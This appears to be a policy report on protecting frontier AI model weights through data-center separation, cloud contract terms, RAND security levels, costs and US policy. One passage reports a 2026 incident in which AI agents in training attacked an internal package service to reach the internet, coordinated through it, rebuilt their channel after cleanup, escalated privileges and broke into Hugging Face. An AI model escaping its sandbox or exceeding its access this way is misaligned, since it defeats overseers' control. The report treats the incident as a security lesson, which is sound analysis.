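A developer can also split the work between a research and training site with a very tight cap on outgoing data and a serving site that runs fixed software under a looser cap. Redwood Research suggested carrying the finished weights between the sites by hand, and giving researchers who use the model heavily a room next to the inner data center, with its own limits on what leaves. Thiergart and colleagues would reduce outgoing data by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only summaries of results. The model could also write plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

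Separation protects unreleased models and training checkpoints very well, but not a model that the developer has copied to the serving site. RAND's design for secure inference sites limits connectivity in exchange for security, a tradeoff that suits a government agency better than a company with millions of customers.

The developer could instead keep its best model internal and sell a weaker one from ordinary regions. This is the simplest solution, and it fits the draft SL5 Standard, which expects frontier models to earn more through internal research than through sales. However, the developer would lose the revenue from selling its best model. A cap on outgoing data that customers could tolerate would also barely delay theft of the weaker model, because smaller models have fewer weights to steal and, as Redwood Research points out, often generate far more text relative to their size. The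 arrangement is therefore safe only while the developer could tolerate the weaker model being stolen. RAND warns that limiting outgoing data may stop being a workable defense if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

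## Arrangements between a shared region and an isolated site

Developers mostly rent something between an ordinary shared region and an air-gapped site: whole servers in a region (arrangement B), a block of servers in a shared building (C), or a room or building that a provider runs for them (D).

### What B, C and D still share

The table shows what usually stays in common with the provider's other customers. A contract can change most of the entries.

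| Shared item | B. Dedicated server in an ordinary region | C. Dedicated cluster in a shared building | D. Dedicated room or building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | All the region's technicians and engineers | The building's technicians and the region's engineers | Remote engineers, and often technicians who also work elsewhere |
| Identity system | The region's | The region's, though the developer can run its own log-ins inside the cluster | The same as in C, unless the provider creates a separate partition |
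| Update channels | The region's firmware and management software | The same software, perhaps on the developer's schedule | The same as in C |
| Backbone | The region's switches and long-distance links | The long-distance links | The long-distance links, unless the developer pays for its own fiber |
| Spare parts | The region's stock | The building's stock | The provider's stock, unless the site keeps its own |
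| Building | The room, entrances, power and cooling | The entrances, power and cooling | For a room, power, cooling and fire systems; for a whole building, possibly the remote center that controls them |

Moving from B to D may leave the identity system and the update channels unchanged. Spare parts are easy to overlook, but a replacement network card may arrive with software that an earlier customer altered.

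Dedicated machines also add little protection if the provider keeps a master key. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, the provider confirmed that its key gave it administrator access to every server without a password. According to the same survey, frontier developers negotiate better terms, using bare-metal clusters and generally giving the operator read-only access.

Read-only access stops an operator from changing the developer's software, but anyone who can read the weights can steal them. The value of this term therefore depends on what the operator can read. Temperatures and error counts reveal little, while a disk or a memory dump could reveal the weights. Nanos and colleagues don't say what developers let operators read, and they cite no contract. A limit on log-ins also leaves the provider in control of the management controllers unless the developer takes them over.

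### Where frontier models run in late 2026

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed its main commercial models as available through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure and its own direct service. Amazon has been its main training partner. In late 2025, Anthropic announced deals for up to a million of Google's AI chips and $30 billion of Azure capacity, and plans to build its own data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack. In the October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, it said its data center construction and bare-metal deployments were growing, and added security goals for both.

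OpenAI's largest sites belong to Stargate, a data center program it announced with SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI said the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was running on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, a name Oracle also uses for its public cloud. OpenAI has also bought capacity from Microsoft, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon.

Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centers, and has described spreading a single training run across several data centers. It has no outside host, but it rents the same kinds of chips to other companies and sells access to Gemini through its public cloud. An intruder in Google's control plane could therefore threaten Google's own models as well as its customers'.

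xAI built its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, for its own use. That did not keep all its weights there, because Microsoft and Oracle began offering xAI's Grok models in their clouds in 2025. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is also among the companies that Nanos and colleagues list as renting accelerators from neoclouds.

These announcements include suppliers, locations and sums of money, but much less about exclusivity. A campus built for one developer presumably has no other customers in its halls, which would make it an example of C or D. Given the name, Oracle may plausibly manage Abilene with much the same software as its public regions, but OpenAI's announcement isn't enough to confirm this. The announcements also don't specify who employs the technicians or whether the management network connects to other sites.

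Subcontracting makes the question harder. Microsoft, Amazon and Google themselves rent from neoclouds, according to Nanos and colleagues. If a developer places a model with one of these three providers, the model could end up in a building run by a company the developer has never examined, unless its contract rules this out.

### What developers promise about their weights

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage severe risks, including weight theft. They note that most such measures remain voluntary.

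Anthropic publishes the most detail about which attackers it does not claim to stop. Its strongest current models have what it calls ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. According to its February 2026 risk report, the security side should protect the weights against most attackers, but it excludes three groups:

- state programs that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks
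- "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights

Anthropic says that stopping state attackers and these insiders would take more investment than it has made so far. ASL-3 excludes state attackers, which puts SL4 and SL5 out of reach. It also excludes these insiders, which arguably leaves it short of SL3, because RAND expects SL3 to stop an insider.

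Anthropic broadened the insider exclusion in May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why in its list of past changes. Anthropic was concerned about a danger that required many people to have an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It therefore concluded that the few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk.

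Some of the ASL-3 controls depend on the cloud provider. Anthropic uses the cloud's built-in policy tools to stop anyone from writing weights to outside storage, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. It also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so that a thief can't use a stolen token from elsewhere. These are sensible defenses against criminals, but the Entra ID flaw showed that a failure inside the provider can let attackers bypass such rules, since customers' log-in restrictions did not apply to Actor tokens.

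*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 blog post, argued that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the post said this had to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose executives could give those teams physical access to the machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. He later pointed to the insider exclusion.

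The dispute then became about who counts as an insider. Habryka, who wrote the post, argued that if the term covered everyone at the cloud companies who could reach the machines, Anthropic had excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. Another Anthropic employee said he had understood the term to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had such access. Habryka guessed there was about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year.

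The theft may be unlikely, but the definition of an insider matters for every arrangement from A to D. A state could recruit the same technician that a rival company could. Anthropic's February 2026 report kept the old wording about access to systems and did not say whether a cloud company's staff are insiders. RAND similarly banned third parties without saying whether a host is one.

Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to this alone. Its policy says that security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be necessary once models could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate AI research. Anthropic says that if it had a clear lead over its competitors, it would delay development as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. According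 to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

The timetable is tight, because Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 it was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, but had not focused on physical security to match. It had also explored which of the slowest-to-change systems would have to change before it could operate behind an air gap, and it planned to deploy some inference systems in isolated environments soon. SL4 does not require a completely isolated network, so a well-separated version of D fits this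 timetable better than E does.

Other developers have published less about hosting. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, both from 2025. OpenAI's framework sets out security controls for its more dangerous models without tying them to a RAND security level. Google DeepMind's recommends RAND's SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it tracks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. xAI's 2025 framework is meant to stop motivated non-state attackers, but not the state attackers that define RAND's top levels.

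Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Under the Code, companies are asked to set a security goal, which must name the attackers their defenses should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final version leaves the level to the company. California's SB 53 goes further in one respect, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

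Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may protect its weights better than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues also complain that phrases such as "as appropriate" leave outsiders with little to check. A developer could keep every promise in a framework worded this way while moving its weights from a private building to a shared one.

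### Why a dedicated site is only a start

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation examined common security standards for the simplest possible case, a training site with one owner and one tenant. Such a site is more isolated than most versions of D, but the foundation still concluded that the standards were not designed for AI training.

Anthropic says it has broadly aligned its program with, and extended for AI, a set of standards that includes two the foundation reviewed, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The foundation considers many of the controls in such standards essential, but says the standards assume an ordinary data center, where the important traffic crosses the site's outer boundary and security equipment can inspect it there. In a training cluster, most of the traffic flows between accelerators at speeds that may make ordinary monitoring infeasible.

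Two other gaps, in the protection of management systems and of checkpoints, would remain if a developer moved into its own building. The foundation wants operators to put management systems in the most protected category of network and to guard checkpoint storage with strict access controls. Stopping a suspected intrusion is also harder on a cluster than on an office network, because shutting the cluster down wastes very expensive computing time. A developer could share its site with no other tenants and still fail SL4, or even SL3, on any of these points.

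Official guidance has a different gap. Guo and Tomlinson cover the computing environment but leave the building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related project. A developer negotiating for a room at a provider's site needs guidance on those subjects.

In May 2024, OpenAI published six security measures that it thought advanced AI would need, including guaranteed network and tenant isolation. It wanted AI systems to be able to work offline, cut off from untrusted networks, and management networks to be designed with similar care. It also wanted protection from weaknesses in the cloud provider, which is a higher standard than keeping customers apart. Amazon's formal proof for its Nitro Isolation Engine partly addresses these requirements for virtual machines, but it does not cover the management network or the people who run it.

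Nanos and colleagues reconstruct a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which one internal service was enough to undo network isolation. OpenAI was training models on tasks in environments that had no internet access but could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. On May 8, an AI agent attacked Artifactory to get internet access and found that it could write files there. Other agents began using the service as a message board, and on May 26 they reached the internet through it.

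OpenAI discovered the activity on July 4 after the agents overloaded the service. It patched the service and cleared the message board, but agents rebuilt the board four days later using directory names. They then broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI detected the agents' escalating privileges on July 19.

The agents were looking for test answers, not weights, and no cloud provider was at fault. But they got out through the package service, the kind of update channel that most dedicated clusters keep. A thief inside a cluster could try to take weights out the same way. To prevent this, the developer would have to apply the cap on outgoing data to that service or deliver packages through a one-way link.

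### A contract for RAND's "boutique service"

RAND did not describe the service that it suspected might meet SL4. The table lists terms that a contract for such a service would need, inferred from RAND's rules and the failures described in earlier sections.

| Subject | What the contract would have to provide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Room | A separate room for the developer's equipment alone, with guards from the developer or a high-end security firm | RAND's rules on eavesdropping and guards |
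| Connections | A complete list of cables, each under the developer's control, with a hardware cap on total outgoing data | RAND's definition of a protected setup |
| Management | Developer control of the management network and controllers, with no provider credential that works inside | RAND's ban on third parties; the stolen keys and forged tokens at Microsoft |
| People | No provider employee inside the protected setup, unless an auditor accepts that person as the developer's own staff | The same ban |
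| Updates | Source code for audits, early warning of flaws, and the developer's consent before any installation | RAND's hardware audits; the malicious Amazon Q release |
| Parts | A separate stock of new parts, and destruction on site of anything that may hold weights | Firmware that outlasts a customer; checkpoints on failed drives |
| Subcontractors | None without the developer's consent, and the same duties for each | Hyperscalers that rent from neoclouds |
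| Notice | Prompt reports of intrusions anywhere in the provider's systems, and of government orders where the law allows | Storm-0558; secret legal orders |
| Testing | The right to inspect the site and to hire outsiders to attack it | Faults that providers had not noticed |

A provider could accept several of these terms without much difficulty. Colocation companies already rent locked rooms to customers who bring their own equipment. Amazon already runs regions apart from its public cloud for secret and top-secret US government work, and Anthropic serves a version of Claude there.

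The staffing term is harder, because a provider's experienced staff are one of the main reasons to use a provider. A developer that wants a small provider crew working only at its site would need its auditor's agreement before signing.

Updates are harder still, because the provider can't promise source code it doesn't own. Much of the firmware belongs to Nvidia and a few other manufacturers. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the small number of suppliers weakens buyers' bargaining power. A provider can at least join Nvidia's program for advance notice of flaws, as Nanos and colleagues recommend, so it has a fix ready when a flaw becomes public.

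The developer also needs a way to check that the provider is keeping to the agreement. Inspectors can count doors and trace cables, but it is harder to prove that no forgotten credential from the public cloud still works inside the room. Outsiders did not notice Cosmos DB's universal key for years. Attack tests are the best available check, but the developer may have to pay for them itself, since Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders to report flaws.

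Contract terms that remove the provider's access protect the weights better than terms that forbid misusing it. An intruder in the provider's systems can't use the management controllers if the provider has handed them over to the developer. If the provider keeps them and only promises not to touch the weights, the developer's only recourse after a theft is to claim damages. A developer with limited bargaining power should therefore ask for control of the management network before it asks for higher damages.

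A site run under all these terms could plausibly meet SL4's rules on premises and access, so RAND's suspicion looks right on those points. The site could not yet meet all of SL4, because its accelerators would still lack the source-code audits and resistance to physical attack that RAND requires. The same would be true in a building the developer owned.

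## What separation costs in money, speed and competitive position

A developer that leaves a provider's shared systems loses the savings from sharing. It pays for its own walls, guards, spare parts and idle machines, and its researchers may work more slowly. Published figures cover only small parts of the total cost, and the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives no prices.

### Construction and delay

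Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, says full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions" of dollars. That figure covers entire sites, including accelerators, power and construction, and doesn't show how much is for security. Anthropic's 2025 deal for Azure capacity was worth $30 billion, so a large site with ordinary security could also cost tens of billions.

The cost of shielding depends on unsettled rules. The draft standard leaves open whether racks need the full 100-decibel reduction in emissions or something weaker. Under the draft, the parts of Directive 705 that a site must follow also depend on which threats concern the developer. For example, a developer worried only about weights and keys might save on soundproofing, because terabytes of data cannot leak through speech, but one worried about research ideas could not. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that current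 standards rarely require enough control of emissions outside classified sites, so commercial builders would be starting almost from scratch.

Delay could cost more than the concrete and copper that separation requires. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its total value. Spread evenly, that is about $10 million for each week of delay. The estimate covers delay of any kind, such as a wait for a grid connection, but slow shielding work or a failed inspection would also leave the accelerators idle.

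### Vetted staff

Wages are probably a small part of the cost of separation. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team of about 100. At an assumed $500,000 per person, the team would cost $50 million a year, about as much as a five-week delay at Carnegie's 100-megawatt site. The draft SL5 rule requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, which would take about ten people because staffing one post around the clock takes roughly five.

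Finding enough people who can pass the vetting would be harder. Thiergart said in 2025 that US clearance processes were too slow for the AI industry, and that many of its technical staff were not US citizens and could not be replaced. She added that frontier engineers would refuse to move to the desert to be near a data center.

To address the last problem, the draft lets remote offices, such as one in San Francisco, join the SL5 Network. But such an office would itself be a Red Zone. Read literally, the rules would require several hundred researchers there to have top-tier vetting or constant escorts. That would cost far more than vetting a data center crew, and the developer would also have to build a shielded office in an expensive city.

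### Idle machines, repairs and updates

In a shared region, a developer can rent extra accelerators for a product launch and return them a month later, and the provider then rents them to someone else. An isolated site needs enough accelerators of its own for its busiest weeks. The surplus can't be rented out in quiet weeks without letting in the outside customers that the site was built to exclude. Machines can't easily be moved elsewhere either, because any hardware that has held weights may have to be wiped or destroyed.

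The developer can use some of the idle hours for its own research. However, accelerators inside a Weight Enclave run only approved code, so a researcher can't test a new idea on an idle one until the code for it is approved.

Slow repairs should waste less capacity than idle machines. Suppose a site has 5,000 accelerator trays, one fails each day, and security rules lengthen the average repair from a day to a week. On average, seven trays would be out of service at any time instead of one, an extra 0.12 percent of the site. A training run can continue on spares if the developer has stocked enough.

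Destroying failed trays would cost much more. If the same site destroyed every failed tray, it would lose 365 a year, or about 7 percent of its stock. The real number would be lower, because technicians could fix many faults on site by changing a cable or a single part. Neither Nevo nor the draft standard estimates these losses or the cost of running older software while inspectors check an update.

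### Slower research

The draft standard lets engineers try out new code outside the Weight Enclaves, so code review mainly delays people who change how the model trains or study its internals. If they do rounds of work one after another, and review lengthens each round from four days to five, they complete 20 percent fewer rounds in the same period. They would lose less if they could work on something else while they waited.

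Incoming data would also take longer to arrive. Under the draft, training data, prompts and code from outside must wait in a physically separate area until automated screening clears them. People review some or all of what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet screen reliably against sophisticated attackers, so a developer could accept this delay and still let in poisoned data.

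Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalization common in US government programs, where each person sees only a small part of the work, would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI, but she offered no measurement. In 2026, Anthropic built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, and that kind of trial could provide one.

### A simple cost model

The money costs can be combined in one expression:

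cost per useful accelerator-hour ∝ (1 + security premium) ÷ utilization

The security premium is the percentage that separation adds to the total cost of owning and running the site. If the building accounts for a quarter of that total, a 40 percent increase in the building's cost creates a 10 percent premium. Utilization is the share of paid-for hours in which the accelerators do useful work.

The table shows how much the cost rises from a starting point of 80 percent utilization and no premium. All the inputs are illustrative.

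| Security premium | 80% utilization | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 14% | 33% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 47% | 76% |
| 20% | 20% | 37% | 60% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 49% | 73% | 108% |

With a 10 percent premium and a fall in utilization from 80 to 70 percent, each useful hour costs about 26 percent more. The fall in utilization alone adds 14 percent, and the premium alone adds 10. Each further drop in utilization of the same size would raise the cost by more than the last. A developer whose utilization fell from 80 to 70 percent would need a seventh more accelerators to do the same work. If it couldn't buy them, it would get an eighth less work done.

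Separation raises costs least for a developer that already fills whole campuses. Its own jobs would keep separate machines busy, so its utilization might fall only from 80 to 78 percent. With a 10 percent premium, its costs would then rise by 13 percent. A smaller developer that rents in bursts might use its own site only half the time, which would raise its costs by 76 percent at the same premium. The few large developers whose models states most want to steal can therefore best afford separation.

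The model leaves out slower research and any sales lost to limits on serving customers. Where encryption between accelerators slows them down, it has the same effect as lower utilization.

### The case against going first

Nevo argues that US AI companies compete so intensely that none can invest heavily in security without falling behind, unless other market leaders do the same. Anthropic likewise says it can't commit to SL4 unilaterally. The extra cost per hour is part of the problem, but a company with enough revenue can pay it, while lost research time is harder to make up.

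Theft can also destroy a lead. Thiergart describes it as giving away very expensive intellectual property for free. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and separation slows its research by 10 percent. It would lose about 1.2 months of its lead in a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, separation would be worth it that year only if it cut the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. If research slowed by 25 percent, separation would have to cut the chance by more than 50 points. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that the case for separation depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which a developer could measure by trying separation.

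The calculation also ignores differences between rivals. Slower research sets a developer back against all its competitors, including those bidding for the same customers. A foreign intelligence service that steals the weights may never compete for those customers. Nevo gives the example of a state that plants a backdoor for use in wartime, which leaves the company's peacetime profits untouched. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise expects private firms to underinvest in security because they don't bear all the harm a breach does to society. The reply is therefore more persuasive to a government than to a company's finance chief.

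Sabotage would hurt the company more directly. Thiergart argues that once AI systems do much of AI research, progress could become so fast that a developer set back by weeks or months might never catch up. On this view, security still matters even when a developer has no lead for a rival to steal. The scenario is speculative, but the isolation that protects weights from theft would also block many saboteurs.

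A developer can reduce the penalty by isolating only its most capable models. The draft standard applies to "covered models", which the developer designates. If protection raised the price of a fifth of its accelerator-hours by 26 percent, its total bill would rise by about 5 percent. The protected share would probably grow, though, because the draft is written mainly for a company approaching fully automated AI research, which would want its best model working on most of its accelerators.

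Rules that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage among the companies they covered, but not against foreign ones. Such rules would first need a standard to enforce. IAPS proposes one that governments could write into procurement and export rules, and that companies could use to prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. The legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that regulators have been incorporating NIST's security publications into their expectations for more than a decade, so even voluntary guidance may end up binding. But the draft SL5 Standard lets a company certify its own buildings, so a company could gain an advantage over its rivals by assessing itself leniently.

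Governments could also pay part of the cost. Thiergart suggests giving companies cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, once they reach a certain security level. The exemptions would probably be worth more, because in Carnegie's model the time a site takes to get power matters far more than energy prices or tax breaks. Opening a 100-megawatt site six months sooner would be worth roughly $250 million, which could pay for a lot of shielding. Approval is also getting harder to obtain. The same legal alert reports that some states and localities have imposed moratoriums on new data centers.

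### Preparing early and switching on later

The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft standard, tries to avoid the competitive problem by separating preparation for SL5 from its use. It formed in March 2025 to give US developers the option of reaching SL5. The draft sets a target of 2028 or 2029 and calls for a developer to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The task force's website gives the activation time as three to six months.

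Under this strategy, a developer would build the right shell, order the right chips and start vetting people, but otherwise keep working much as it does now. It would disconnect the site and enforce the rules that slow work only when a model became dangerous or valuable enough. In the cost model, it would pay the 10 percent premium from the start but keep its utilization at 80 percent until activation. A useful hour would cost 10 percent more before activation and 26 percent more afterward.

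Waiting has risks that the model doesn't include. If someone steals the weights a week before activation, isolating the network won't get them back. Machines that spent two years online could also carry hidden malware into the isolated network, so the developer would have to inspect them and reinstall their software during the switch. Six months is a long time if capabilities are improving quickly, so the developer would have to decide to switch before it had the AI model that justified doing so.

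The target date may also be too late. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic thinks a similar point could come as soon as early 2027. The Task Force thinks the industry, on the default path, will probably not reach SL5 before AI automates AI research. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the effort was "probably about three years late".

### What cannot be added later

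Switching on within six months works only if the slowest measures are already in place.

| Choice | When the developer has to make it | What adding it later would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Site and building shell | Before choosing the site and drawing up the layout | Rebuilding walls, floors and entrances around running machines |
| Room shielding and filtered power | During design and construction | Emptying the hall, or relying on shielded racks for part of the protection |
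| Network layout | Before laying cables | New conduits and switches, and perhaps moving a training run into one building |
| Accelerator security features | Before tapeout, when the manufacturer finalizes the chip's design | Buying new chips |
| Vetted custodians | Well before activation | Possible at any time, but slow |
| Signed code, two-person approval, network encryptors and caps on outgoing data | Before or during activation | Possible within months if the developer has tested them first |

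The draft says that chip features must come before tapeout and that builders should design shielding into the structure as far as practicable. It also says that the layers of fences and controlled areas around a Red Zone should influence the choice of site. The last two rows are inferences from how the measures work. They also assume that the company has prepared, since one that had never signed its research code could hardly start in the same month it cut its network connections.

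Chips have the strictest deadline. Thiergart and colleagues say manufacturers need years to develop these features and that buyers can't influence a design once it is finished. A developer that wants suitable accelerators in 2028 or 2029 therefore has to persuade Nvidia or another supplier to include the features soon, probably before it knows whether it will ever activate SL5. Carefully verified software could compensate for some missing features, but not for missing tamper protection.

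It is less clear whether existing buildings can be converted. IAPS says that building security in from the start is simpler, cheaper and sometimes necessary, but Nevo wants the US government to study which existing government and commercial sites it could convert. A hall built for one customer, with its own entrances and cable routes, would be a much better candidate than one floor of a busy cloud region. Companies are choosing between these layouts now. IAPS reports that they plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centers.

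### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo doubts that companies will prepare fast enough without help and proposes a national effort lasting two to three years. The White House would coordinate the effort, which would include the defense, energy and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The work would cover hardware, software, staff, facilities and joint operations such as sharing intelligence about threats. Every quarter, the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them as a hostile state would, including with break-ins and unpublished software flaws.

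After a feasibility study, the defense or energy department would support small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. These sites would test the technology and train staff. In an emergency, they could also house a model found to be critical only after training. Full-scale sites would follow. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

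Starting with a small pilot makes sense because so many of the costs are unknown. It would show what shielding, escorts and repairs cost before anyone spent tens of billions. Government ownership is a harder choice for a developer. It would spread the cost to taxpayers and bring in people with experience of hostile states, but it would also replace a commercial host with one that has the power to restrict the developer's business. The developer would need firm rules on who could reach the weights.

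### US policy in 2025 and 2026

The US government has adopted parts of this agenda, mainly for its own use of AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, includes building high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, these must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) adds that, under the plan, defense, intelligence and commerce officials would work with industry to develop new technical standards for these sites.

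Congress made some of this legally binding in the defense act for fiscal 2026. Lawfare reports that section 1513 mandates cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the Defense Department adopts, and that these will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. Developers that sell to the Pentagon would have to meet standards that rivals without such contracts could ignore. The act's section on data centers at military bases covers energy and usage requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

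Representative Houchin's June 2026 proposal for the next defense act, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Houchin, 2026), comes closer to Nevo's pilots. It would create a program to build and test data centers that can resist attacks by states, including sites or devices that only run finished models. The Defense Department would also have to produce budgets and cost estimates for building new sites or converting old ones, which the public debate lacks. Another amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the department assess the value of its own centralized, highly secure project to develop artificial general intelligence. The fact that these amendments were offered does not mean the House adopted them. The bill was still unfinished in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke,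 2026) compared the version passed by the House with the one from the Senate's armed services committee.

Cloud companies are building more separate capacity for classified work. In June 2026, Amazon opened a cloud for companies' own classified workloads (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). It also offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, so in that case the provider is subsidizing the government. A month later, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) described a plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centers accredited for compartmented intelligence. These projects suggest that providers will separate their systems when a customer insists and can pay. But accreditation for classified data is not the same as SL5, so a frontier developer would still have to ask about management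 networks, chips and limits on outgoing data.

In November 2026, the US Army announced an offer of land at nine bases for private AI data centers. The terms quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers on Military* (Wilkins, 2026) are about power and long leases. The Army prefers projects that combine a power plant with a data center and won't consider a data center alone. A base could give a developer land and perhaps a guarded perimeter, but the developer would still have to pay for nearly everything inside the fence that SL5 requires.
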